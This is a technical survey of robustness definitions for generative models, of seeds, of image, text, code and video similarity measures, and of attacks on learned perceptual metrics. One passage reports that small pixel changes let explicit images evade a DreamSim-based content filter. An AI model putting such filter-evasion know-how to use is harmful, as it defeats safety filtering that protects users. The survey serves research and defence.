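# Robustness of Generative Models: Defining and Verifying That Similar Inputs Give Similar Content

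## What robustness means when there is no label

In machine learning, a model is robust if small changes to its input do not cause large or harmful changes in its output. Researchers first developed this idea for classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. A classifier should still label a photograph of a panda "panda" after someone alters its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Generative models instead produce images, video or text from a typed request (a prompt) or a list of numbers supplied by a program. Someone who misspells a word in a prompt still wants the picture they asked for, and an engineer may want proof that the model will produce it. This requirement is harder to define precisely than it is for classifiers, because two pictures can both be good answers and have almost no pixel values in common.

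### The definition for classifiers

Write F(x) for the label that a classifier F gives to an input x, and ‖x − x'‖ for the distance between x and a changed version x'. The classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

F(x') = F(x) for every x' with ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives the property in this form. The inputs within distance ε of x form a norm ball, where a norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. An input neighbourhood is the set of changed inputs that count as close to the original, and a norm ball is the simplest kind. The choice of norm matters as much as the radius. In a greyscale picture of 10,000 pixels, if size means the largest change to any one pixel, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel change by 0.1. In Euclidean distance that same change has size 10, so a ball of radius 0.1 excludes it.

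An adversarial example is an input x' that looks like x but gets the wrong label. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that changes invisible to a person could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks with a different number of layers or different training data. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one so that the model gives the wrong output.

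One adversarial example is enough to show that a classifier is not robust at x. Searching for one is called falsification. A failed search does not prove robustness, because the neighbourhood of x holds more points than anyone can try and a better search may succeed. A certificate is a proved bound that covers every x' in the neighbourhood. For a classifier, it is usually a radius within which the label cannot change, as in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Certificates take a lot of computation. The tutorial cites a proof that complete verification, which always ends in a yes or a no, is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero). Every known complete method can take impractically long as such networks grow, so most current work uses incomplete methods, which sometimes end without an answer.

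A certificate for one picture does not guarantee robustness at another. Global robustness would require it at every input, but taken literally, this requirement is nearly useless for labels. A panda picture can be turned into a gibbon picture in steps shorter than ε. If no step may change the label, the classifier must call the gibbon a panda, and the same argument applies to every other picture. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same point by noting that any two classes would need a strip of width ε between them where both labels were acceptable. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* gives inputs in the strip an extra label meaning "cannot certify". Other researchers use other solutions, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition. Global properties are also much harder to check, as *Towards Proving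 the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) noted, because both inputs can vary, whereas a local check holds one of them constant.

### What goes wrong with content

Models that output content are open to the same kind of attack. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) cites attacks that made speech recognisers transcribe any phrase the attacker chose, and others that made tumours disappear from reconstructed medical images. The paper sets out to extend robustness certificates from labels to images, text and sets, but notes that it is "not immediately obvious" what the goal should be.

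The condition F(x') = F(x) is too strict for an image generator. Changing one input number in the sixth decimal place will shift some pixel by a shade, so every useful generator would violate the condition. A robustness definition for generators has to require similar outputs instead, and similarity, unlike equality between labels, comes in degrees. Two pictures can differ in brightness, in the breed of dog they show, or in whether they show a dog at all, so whoever defines robustness has to choose a distance that ranks these differences sensibly.

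Inputs are also difficult because prompts are discrete. A pixel value can change by 0.001, but a prompt has to change by at least one character, and even that may change what the user is asking for. For example, changing one letter turns "a photo of a cat" into "a photo of a cot". One advantage of discreteness is that small neighbourhoods are finite. A prompt of forty letters has 40 × 25 = 1,000 variants with one wrong letter, and a tester can run them all. With five wrong letters, there are more than six trillion.

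Most generators also take a seed, a random draw that makes them give different outputs for the same input. Running one prompt twice might produce pictures of different dogs in different gardens.

### The general template and its open choices

Outputs that are similar but never identical call for a distance d in place of the equals sign, and that is Kumar and Goldstein's answer. Their inputs are lists of real numbers, and their neighbourhood is a Euclidean ball. Discrete prompts need a neighbourhood of another kind, such as all prompts with at most a few typing errors. With N(x) for whichever input neighbourhood applies and f for the generator, the property becomes

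d(f(x), f(x')) ≤ δ for every x' in N(x).

The general definition reduces to the classifier definition when N(x) is a norm ball, d is 0 for equal labels and 1 for unequal ones, and δ is 0. It also allows gradual change, which labels do not. A generator can move from pandas to gibbons in small steps, each within δ, so a global version of the definition no longer forces every output to be the same. Twenty such steps may add up to a change of 20δ. δ must be chosen sensibly, because the bound is vacuous if no two outputs of the generator are more than δ apart.

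Some researchers let the permitted change in output grow with the change in input. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) defines Lipschitz robustness as requiring the distance between outputs to be at most a constant L times the distance between inputs. This is stricter than a fixed limit over the same ball, because it also rules out a sudden jump in output between two nearly identical inputs.

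The template as written is a worst-case requirement, meaning that the bound must hold for every change. A weaker requirement is that the bound hold for a large share of random changes, which *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed under the name probabilistic robustness. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues develop this idea in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*. In their version, two inputs are drawn at random from a model of realistic inputs, and the Lipschitz bound must hold with high probability given that the two are close together. They chose this version partly because most trained networks could not meet a worst-case bound over all inputs.

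Whether a model should be robust on average or for every variant of a prompt depends on where the changes come from. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 one-letter variants of a prompt give acceptable pictures. That is an excellent result for people who mistype at random, but someone who wants the bad picture can try all thousand and find it. Robustness for every variant is also the logically stronger requirement. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a uniform bound on a model's reaction to the smallest edits guarantees a high overall robustness score, while a high overall score guarantees only that the reaction is small on average.

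The template compares one output with another. This report calls such a requirement an output-similarity property. A conformity property instead requires each output to fit a fixed description, such as the request, whether or not it resembles the original output. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) uses a conformity property, specifying a set of inputs and a set of permissible outputs for them.

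If a generator draws a brown terrier for the prompt "a dog" and a grey poodle when the prompt contains a typing error, conformity holds but output-similarity fails. If it instead draws the same cat for both prompts, output-similarity holds even though neither image shows a dog. Output-similarity implies conformity only when the first output fits the description well enough that every output within δ of it also fits.

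The difference matters for writing the proof. Mangal and colleagues separate safety properties, which constrain each run of a program by itself, from relational properties, which compare two runs, and they point out that the tools for safety properties are more mature. Conformity is a safety property. Output-similarity looks relational, but it can be treated as a safety property in the local case, where x is fixed, if the generator is deterministic. An engineer can then compute f(x) once and treat everything within δ of it as permissible. This does not work when both inputs vary.

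Evaluators who cannot write down a permissible set often compare scores instead. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) lists three such measures: the change in a task score after a disturbance, its variation across equivalent prompts or seeds, and its worst value over a set of disturbances. An unchanged score is weak evidence on its own, since a generator that is equally bad before and after the disturbance also shows no change.

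### Seeds: an example with two numbers

The template has f(x) in it as though one input had one output. To see how much depends on the treatment of seeds, take a generator whose "picture" is just two numbers:

g(c, z) = (c + z, c − z).

Here c stands for the prompt, and the seed z is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. When c = 0, the outputs lie on the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). Changing c to 0.1 shifts the whole segment at right angles to itself by √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141.

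| Comparison | c unchanged | c moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed, distance between outputs | 0 | 0.141 |
| Fresh seeds, average distance | 0.943 | 0.966 |
| Fresh seeds, largest possible distance | 2.828 | 2.832 |
| Wasserstein distance between distributions | 0 | 0.141 |
| Total variation distance between distributions | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the engineer has set δ at 0.15. If both runs use the same seed, every pair of outputs is 0.141 apart, so the generator is robust. This is the right comparison for a designer who keeps the seed fixed while rewording a prompt.

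With fresh seeds, the generator fails even when the input c doesn't change. About 90 percent of output pairs are more than 0.15 apart when c is fixed, and about 96 percent are when c changes. A tester who reported only the second number would attribute to the input change a failure rate that is nearly all due to the seed. Fresh-seed comparisons therefore need a baseline with no input change, and even then they mostly measure how varied the generator's outputs are, which many users consider a strength.

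The last two rows compare whole distributions of outputs. Both use a coupling, which is a rule for pairing the random outputs of one input with those of the other. Using the same seed twice is one coupling, and drawing two independent seeds is another. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between paired outputs that any coupling can give. In the example, the two segments lie on parallel lines 0.141 apart, so the average can't be smaller than 0.141. The same-seed coupling gives exactly that value, so the generator is robust by this measure too.

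Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) gives an equivalent definition: the smallest probability, over all couplings, that two paired outputs differ at all. The two segments have no point in common, so every pair differs and the distance is 1, the maximum. By this measure, the generator is as far from robust as possible. The distance would also be 1 if c moved by 0.0001 or by 10.

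*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses nearly the same picture, two parallel lines a distance θ apart. The Wasserstein distance between them is |θ|, while total variation jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as θ is not zero. The paper is concerned with training, where a measure that jumps like this gives the learning procedure no direction to improve in. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) makes the general point that measures based on overlap can detect that two distributions are disjoint, but not how far apart they are.

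Total variation is still useful because its guarantee survives any later processing. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues observed this in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), where they studied a property of the same form as the template, in which similar people must receive similar distributions over outcomes. If the total variation distance is at most 0.01, no filter or downstream program can make the probability of any outcome differ by more than one percentage point. A small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a filter accepts an output of the two-number generator only when its numbers add up to less than 0.1. Every output passes at c = 0 and none passes at c = 0.1, although the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions is only 0.141.

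Total variation also works better for text than for images. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every sequence of words some probability, so its output distributions always overlap and the distance can take intermediate values. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* accordingly defines robustness by the divergence between the output distributions before and after a few edits to the input.

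The same-seed and Wasserstein figures agree in the table, but they don't have to. If outputs stay within δ for every seed, the Wasserstein distance is at most δ. The converse is false. If the generator were changed to flip the sign of z once c reaches 0.1, the segment of possible outputs would stay where it was and the Wasserstein distance would still be 0.141, but two outputs with the same seed could be 2.83 apart. The designer with the fixed seed would think the program was broken, though somebody who sees one picture per prompt would never notice the change.

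A conformity property avoids most of this problem. Suppose the request is "a point within 0.2 of the line through the original segment". Every output at c = 0.1 lies 0.141 from that line, whatever the seed, so the generator conforms even when two of its outputs are 2.8 apart. However, somebody has to define the request as a set of acceptable outputs. For real images, that usually means trusting a scoring model, a network trained to score how well an image matches a text.

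### Stability, sensitivity and the generator that ignores its prompt

ISO/IEC (2023), in standard 24029-2 on formal methods for neural networks, define stability as the "extent to which the output of a neural network remains the same" when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. Read literally, these are opposite descriptions of the same quantity, but their criteria differ. For a classifier, a stability criterion is met if a decision holds for every input in a domain, and a check by formal methods can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A sensitivity criterion usually sets a threshold on how far the output may vary, and ISO/IEC recommend it for regression and interpolation, which have numerical outputs. The template with its δ is therefore closer to a sensitivity criterion than to a stability criterion.

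ISO/IEC also specify that a stability criterion suits a domain in which the expected answers are already known to be similar. Generator tests can easily break this condition, for example by including both "cat" and "cot" in one neighbourhood.

Part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, defines stability more strictly. In the draft of December 8, 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) define it as the ability to produce "invariant output" under specified disturbances, and use sensitivity for outputs that stay within a certain neighbourhood or for changes in the model's confidence. Under that wording, an image generator whose pixels shift by a shade is not stable, regardless of image quality. No record up to spring 2026 shows the draft as an International Standard. BSI published the British edition of the draft, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), on February 2, and the Serbian standards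 body lists the ISO/IEC text at stage 40.60, the close of voting, as of April 28. Whether it has since been published is unconfirmed.

The notes to the 2023 definitions also distinguish noise in the input from informative changes. According to the first note, a stable network is less likely to change its output in response to noise. The note on sensitivity says that a more sensitive network is "less likely" to respond to informative changes, which contradicts the definition above it and is presumably an error for "more likely". With that correction, the notes describe what people want from a generator, which is to ignore a typing error but respond when "cat" becomes "dog".

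The template covers only the first half of that, and a useless generator can satisfy it perfectly. If we replace the two-number generator with g(c, z) = (z, −z), which ignores c, the same-seed distance, the Wasserstein distance and the total variation distance are all 0 for any change to c. The fresh-seed comparison still shows a difference, but even that disappears if the generator returns the same picture for every prompt and seed. No attack can break that generator's robustness, and certifying it takes one line.

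Dwork and colleagues met the same difficulty in fairness, where a procedure that gives everyone the same distribution over outcomes always treats similar people similarly. They made similar treatment a constraint and, among the procedures that satisfy it, chose the one with the smallest expected loss. The loss represents the interests of the vendor, the party that wants people classified. For a generator, the natural loss is how badly an output fits its prompt. A conformity property includes part of that loss in the definition, but testing with a single description is not enough, because a generator that always returns the same picture of a dog satisfies the request "a dog" however it is mistyped. The tester has to add requests that no single picture can satisfy together, such as a dog on its own and an empty room.

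## How similarity between outputs is measured

The requirement d(f(x), f(x')) ≤ δ does not specify the distance d, and the choice of d alone may determine whether a generator passes a robustness test. Images have the most candidate distances because engineers needed to measure compression damage long before prompted generators existed.

### Images

The simplest distances compare images pixel by pixel. If x and y are images with n pixel values each, their mean squared error is

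MSE(x, y) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The mean squared error (MSE) between two images is the squared Euclidean distance between them divided by n, the number of pixel values in each image. Engineers usually report it on a logarithmic scale as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means the images are more similar.

Pixel error treats all changes of the same size alike, even when people judge them differently. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, give the example of a brightened and a blurred copy of a photograph with equal PSNR, a measure based on pixel error. Viewers rated the brightened copy 4.4 and the blurred copy 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among all pairs with equal PSNR in TID2013, a database of distorted photographs with human ratings, PSNR matched people's preferences 51.1 percent of the time, which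 is close to chance.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches. Write μ for the mean of a patch, σ² for its variance and σₓᵧ for the covariance between the two patches. Then

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. One factor compares brightness, the other contrast and structure. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1. A tiny shift can ruin it. Suppose a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, and a generator moves them all one pixel to the right. The means and variances stay the same, but every black pixel now lines up with a white one, so the covariance changes sign and SSIM drops to about −1, its minimum. A viewer would see the same stripes.

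Kumar and Goldstein also use a total variation distance for images, which is different from the distance of the same name between probability distributions. It subtracts one image from the other and adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the result. If every pixel brightens equally, the subtraction leaves a uniform image and the distance is 0. This is sensible for a slight change in exposure, but it also means that an all-black picture is at distance 0 from an all-white one.

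LPIPS, which a team led by Richard Zhang introduced in 2018, compares the internal activations of a vision network instead of pixels. It runs both images through a network that has learned to classify photographs, records the activations at several layers and subtracts one set from the other. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, give a formula that amounts to

d(x, y) = Σⱼ (1/Nⱼ) Σₚ ‖wⱼ ⊙ (aⱼₚ(x) − aⱼₚ(y))‖².

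Here aⱼₚ(x) is the list of activations at layer j and position p, Nⱼ is the number of positions in that layer, and wⱼ contains a weight for each channel. The weights come from human judgements in a dataset called BAPPS. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes two tasks in the dataset, with about 484,000 judgements in total. In the main task, people see a reference patch and two distorted versions and choose the version closer to the reference. In the other, they decide whether two patches look the same.

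An LPIPS value has no natural unit, which makes δ hard to set. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats values below 0.2 as similar and values above 0.3 as visibly different, whereas Ghazanfari and colleagues put the point at which people notice a difference at 0.5. A generator whose worst output lies at 0.4 would pass by one of these limits and fail by the other. The value also depends on image size. When Saini and colleagues enlarged the TID2013 pictures from 256 to 512 pixels on the short side, the rank correlation between LPIPS and human ratings fell from 0.757 to 0.661. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.)

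Newer measures such as DreamSim use embeddings from larger networks. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for an input, and related inputs get embeddings that point in similar directions. DreamSim joins an image's embeddings from DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP into one vector. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. DreamSim was tuned on human choices between synthetic pictures that differ in pose, perspective or number of objects, so it responds to content more than LPIPS does. But it gives only one number for each pair of images. If one picture changes a cow's pose and another replaces the cow but keeps the pose, DreamSim ranks them the same way regardless of which difference matters to the user.

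CLIPScore compares an image with a text. CLIP's developers trained it on images and their captions so that a matching pair gets similar embeddings. With T for its text encoder and V for its image encoder, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, define the score of image y for text t as

CLIPScore(t, y) = max(100 · cos(T(t), V(y)), 0).

The score compares an image with its text, so it can be used to check conformity properties, and Zhang and colleagues use it this way in a hypothesis test. Equal scores are weak evidence that two outputs resemble each other. Two images whose embeddings are each 70 degrees from the text's embedding both score 34, but their embeddings can be 140 degrees apart.

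### Text and code

The oldest text measures count shared words. The Jaccard distance between two sets of words is 1 minus the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. "Take the tablets" and "do not take the tablets" share three words out of five, so their distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. "Take the tablets" and "swallow your pills" share none, so their distance is 1. The opposite instruction is therefore closer to the original than the paraphrase is, and a patient who relied on a generator whose robustness guarantee used this distance could be told to stop a treatment.

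Embedding similarity handles the paraphrase better, because an encoder can place "tablets" near "pills". Zhang and colleagues use it on inputs to keep only typing errors that preserve a prompt's meaning. They accept a changed prompt only if the cosine similarity between its CLIP embedding and the original's is above a threshold, which is meant to exclude slips such as "a red bell" for "a red ball". Embedding similarity can still miss negation. The two instructions about tablets have the same topic, and an encoder that groups sentences by topic can give them almost the same vector.

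Entailment is a stricter criterion. One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second, and a trained classifier can estimate whether this holds. If an evaluator requires entailment in both directions, two texts are equivalent only if each entails the other. Instructions are neither true nor false, so the evaluator must first reword them as statements. "The patient should take the tablets" and "the patient should not take the tablets" then contradict each other, so neither entails the other and they correctly count as different. But the criterion is often too strict. "The patient should take the tablets with water" entails "the patient should take the tablets", but the reverse does not hold. A harmless extra detail therefore counts as a change of meaning, and long answers almost always contain such details.

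Evaluators can also ask a language model whether two texts give the same advice. The question can specify which differences count, such as the dose but not the tone. The judge's answer may depend on how the evaluator words the question, the judge's random seed and which text comes first. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, addressed this order effect in models that judge pairs of images by averaging each model's scores over both orders. Because the judge is also a generative model, evaluators need to test its robustness before using it to test another model's.

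Code is easier to compare in one respect, because a computer can run it. An evaluator can give two programs the same inputs and use the share of inputs on which their results differ as the distance. Renaming every variable leaves that distance at 0, although it changes much of the text. However, the chosen inputs may miss a difference. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged agrees with the absolute-value function on 0, 1 and 5, and differs from it only on negative numbers. More tests reduce this risk but can't remove it in general, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they agree on all inputs. Comparing results also shows differences that comparing pass marks would hide, because two programs that both fail a test may have returned different wrong answers.

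### Video and sets of outputs

An evaluator can turn any image distance into a video distance by applying it to each pair of matching frames and averaging the results. This average doesn't capture how the video changes from one frame to the next. Suppose one copy of a video is 2 percent too bright throughout, and another alternates between 2 percent too bright and 2 percent too dark. Both copies have the same amount of pixel error in every frame, even though the second one flickers.

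Motion measures estimate how far each point moves from one frame to the next, then compare the movements in two videos. A temporal consistency measure needs only one video. It shifts each frame along its estimated motion and checks how well the result matches the next frame. A frozen video gets a perfect consistency score, so a tester also has to check that the requested action takes place.

Saini and colleagues compared videos with a network that processes several frames at once. On the 240 pairs of compressed and original 4K videos they used to choose their settings, their measure reached a rank correlation of 0.786 with human ratings, against 0.611 for VMAF, a standard industry measure, and 0.562 for PSNR. On 120 held-out pairs, VMAF did slightly better, at 0.932 to 0.912. Motion is also the harder part to score in generated video. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (2026) ranked 12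 methods by automatic scores and by people's choices. The rankings agreed strongly on whether objects persist and keep their appearance, but only moderately on whether motion continues smoothly. Even when rankings agree strongly, a tester cannot work out from that agreement which absolute score to use as δ.

Other measures compare whole sets of outputs, which suits cases where no output has an obvious counterpart to compare it with. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports LPIPS and pixel error for several methods of altering images, but one of them generates a new image from a class label. The distances for that method are therefore between two different images of the same class, so a high value does not indicate a fault.

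The Fréchet distance starts by passing both sets through a vision network. It then summarises each set of embeddings by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and computes

F = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With an image network this is the Fréchet inception distance, and with a video network the Fréchet video distance. Only means and covariances enter the formula. In one dimension, a set with half its values at −1 and half at 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, so it is at distance 0 from a standard bell curve. For small sets of altered images, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) adds that the result is sensitive to preprocessing and sample size.

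A worse problem for robustness is that pooling the outputs discards the information about which input produced each one. If typing errors made a generator draw dogs for all the cat prompts and cats for all the dog prompts, the pooled set of pictures could stay the same, and the Fréchet distance would then be 0.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of outputs using a kernel k, a function that is large when two outputs are close. Its square is the average of k within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. Unlike the Fréchet distance, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions if the kernel is Gaussian, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2s²). However, the width s is hard to choose. If two generators each always return a single output, and those outputs are 0.141 apart, the MMD between them is 0.141 with s = 1, 0.0014 with s =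 100 and 1.414 with s = 0.01. With s = 0.01, it would also be 1.414 if the outputs were 10 apart, so it no longer shows how far apart they are.

Neither number is enough to show whether two sets of samples come from different distributions. Zhang and colleagues point out that MMD measures a distance, and a tester still needs a statistical test to decide whether that distance could be due to chance.

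A tester may also want one number for the spread of outputs across a whole neighbourhood. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) considers the smallest cosine between any two embeddings of altered copies of an image. This measure gives −1, the worst possible value, for two opposite vectors, but only −0.5 for three vectors spaced evenly around a circle, even though the three are spread all the way around it.

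### Three vectors that break the triangle inequality

Unlike ordinary distances, cosine distance can violate the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), which means that a detour through b can be shorter than the direct route. For unit vectors a, b and c at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the distances from a to b and from b to c are both 1 − cos 60° = 0.5. The distance from a to c is 1 − cos 120° = 1.5, which is more than their sum of 1.

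These cosine distances do satisfy the relaxed triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c)), with γ = 2, because 1.5 ≤ 2 × 1. The same constant works for all unit vectors, since their cosine distance is half their squared Euclidean distance. If two steps have Euclidean lengths p and q, the direct length is at most p + q, and (p + q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q², so the direct cosine distance is at most twice the sum of the cosine distances of the two steps. No smaller constant works in general. For two equal turns of angle θ in the same direction, the direct distance is 1 + cos θ times the sum of the two steps, and this factor approaches 2 as θ shrinks. LPIPS is also a sum of squares, and Kumar and Goldstein give it the same γ.

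Proofs depend on the triangle inequality because they have to cover outputs that nobody has computed. A typical argument shows that f(x) and f(x') are both within r of some output b, so they are within 2r of each other. Kumar and Goldstein's proof has this form, and its bound doubles if the inequality holds only up to a factor of γ = 2. The bound can grow further when an argument chains more steps together. With a squared Euclidean distance, twenty equal steps of δ in a straight line add up to 400δ instead of 20δ.

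Taking the square root of the distance restores the triangle inequality, as *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) notes for cosine distance. In the example, the two steps become 0.707 each and the direct distance becomes 1.225, which is less than their sum of 1.414. The root keeps distances in the same order, so agreement with human choices stays the same. But it doesn't tighten the typical argument's bound. Two steps of √r give 2√r, and squaring that to return to the original scale gives 4r, the same bound as the relaxed inequality.

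| Distance | Triangle inequality | Unequal outputs that can be at distance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, between pixels | Yes | None |
| Total variation, between images | Yes | A picture and a uniformly brightened copy |
| 1 − SSIM | No | None |
| LPIPS | Relaxed, γ = 2 | Images with the same weighted activations |
| Cosine, as in DreamSim | Relaxed, γ = 2 | Images whose embeddings have the same direction |
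| Jaccard, between word sets | Yes | "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" |
| Share of tests with different results | Yes | Programs that differ only on untested inputs |
| Fréchet, in the squared form above | Relaxed, γ = 2 | Sets with equal means and covariances |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Yes | None |
| Score from a language-model judge | No guarantee | Any pair the judge treats as equivalent |

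### Attacks on learned measures

The measures that follow human judgement most closely rely on neural networks, and they can be fooled in the same way as classifiers. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on the BAPPS dataset. They kept the 12,227 examples in which all the human voters had chosen the same distorted patch as closer to the reference, then altered that patch until the measure rated the other one as closer. Their main attack changed each pixel in up to 30 small steps, in the direction that increased the measured distance. It moved no pixel by more than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4 of 255 brightness levels.

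The most widely used version of LPIPS, built on a network called AlexNet, had agreed with the voters on 11,303 of the examples. The attack reversed 78 percent of those choices, and 88 percent for a version built on the larger VGG network. Plain Euclidean distance did much better, with 24 percent reversed, as did DISTS, a learned measure that compares texture as well as structure, with 21 percent. SSIM was in between at 54 percent. Changing a single pixel was enough to reverse 82 percent of the AlexNet version's correct choices, although one altered pixel in a 64 by 64 patch may be visible. Ghildyal and Liu based their claim that people would not notice the changes on pixel error and their own inspection of the pictures, not on new votes.

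An attacker can fool a similarity measure without knowing which one the tester uses. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered patches by shifting pixels slightly to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tested other measures on the same patches. The patches reversed between 2 and 31 percent of the choices that each measure had got right. Another 20 steps of the pixel attack raised that share from 6 to 43 percent for the VGG version of LPIPS and from 4 to 12 percent for Euclidean distance.

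Adversarial attacks on a similarity metric can make similar images seem different, which causes a false alarm in a robustness test. Ghazanfari and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.05 and moved nearly every image in a validation set beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5 from its original. Attacks can also make different images seem similar, which is more dangerous because it would let a bad output pass. Croce and colleagues altered sexually explicit images by at most 8 of 255 levels per pixel to bring their embeddings close to those of harmless ones. A filter that labelled each image by its nearest neighbour under DreamSim recognised 95.6 percent of the explicit images before the attack and 5.4 percent after it.

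These results do not carry over directly to tests of generators, because a person who types prompts cannot set individual pixels. The risk returns when someone optimises against the measure. A tester who searches for the input with the largest LPIPS change may find one that raises LPIPS without noticeably changing the picture. A developer who trains a generator to keep LPIPS low may train it to change the picture in ways LPIPS misses. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) cites work in which training with a vulnerable measure made restored images look worse.

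### Measures that resist attack

R-LPIPS keeps the LPIPS formula but learns its weights from attacked images. Each training step finds the small change to one distorted patch that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered patch. For distortions produced by neural networks, an attack lowered ordinary LPIPS's agreement with human votes from 83.5 to 70.0 percent, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0 to 75.2 percent. This gain is modest, and Croce and colleagues found much less protection in 2025 when they repeated the test with a stronger attack on the reference image, which affects the comparisons with both distorted patches at once. Under that attack, R-LPIPS's agreement fell from 72.8 to 7.0 percent on BAPPS, the dataset that supplied its training examples.

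LipSim offers a proof. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, trained a network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, but built it from layers that can never increase the distance between two inputs. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz. If f is the network and every embedding has length 1, then for any change η to an image x and any other image y,

|d(x + η, y) − d(x, y)| = |⟨f(x + η) − f(x), f(y)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖η‖.

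The equality holds because cosine distance between unit vectors is 1 minus their inner product. The first inequality holds because f(y) has length 1, and the second is the 1-Lipschitz property. Therefore, no attack can change the measured distance by more than the Euclidean size of the alteration.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. DreamSim agrees with people on 96.2 percent of examples in NIGHTS, the dataset of human choices used to tune it, while the version of LipSim trained for the most robustness agrees on 82.9 percent. Ghazanfari and colleagues could certify a correct choice on 66.4 percent of examples for changes up to a Euclidean size of 36/255, and on 23.5 percent for changes up to 108/255, or about 0.42. These changes are small, since altering every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by one level out of 255 produces a change of size 1.5.

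Croce and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on adversarially attacked images and measured similarity by the cosine distance between its embeddings. Their method has no proof of robustness, but it got better results in practice. The table gives their results on NIGHTS as the percentage of choices that match people's.

| Measure | No attack | Each pixel may change by 4/255 | Euclidean change up to 3 |
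|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Robust CLIP, not tuned on NIGHTS | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 |

Robust training raised the same CLIP encoder's accuracy on unaltered images from 87.2 to 92.3 percent, although such training usually lowers it. The protection is much weaker for low-level distortions. On BAPPS, the best robust CLIP measure in this comparison chose correctly only about 30 percent of the time when pixels could change by up to 4/255.

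Gushchin and colleagues trained another measure to preserve the ranking of attacked images relative to unaltered ones. Under attacks not used in training, its rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.60 and 0.84, compared with 0.30 to 0.57 previously. They also proved a limit on its error, but the theorem applies to a batch of images on which the training loss is already small. Unlike LipSim's bound, it does not cover every possible change to a new image.

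### How well measures agree with people

A measure that resists attack is still of little use if it ranks ordinary pictures differently from human viewers. Saini and colleagues compared 17 measures in October 2026, including two versions of their own measure, JLD. JLD takes activations from an early layer of a vision network and keeps only the directions that most affect the network's final output. It is not trained on human ratings. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings, first averaged over four databases of mostly distorted photographs and then on PIPAL, which contains images from restoration programs and generative networks.

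| Measure | Distorted photographs | PIPAL |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.760 | 0.255 |
| SSIM | 0.749 | 0.363 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.802 | 0.612 |
| VSI | 0.915 | 0.450 |
| DreamSim | 0.871 | 0.759 |
| JLD | 0.926 | 0.624 |

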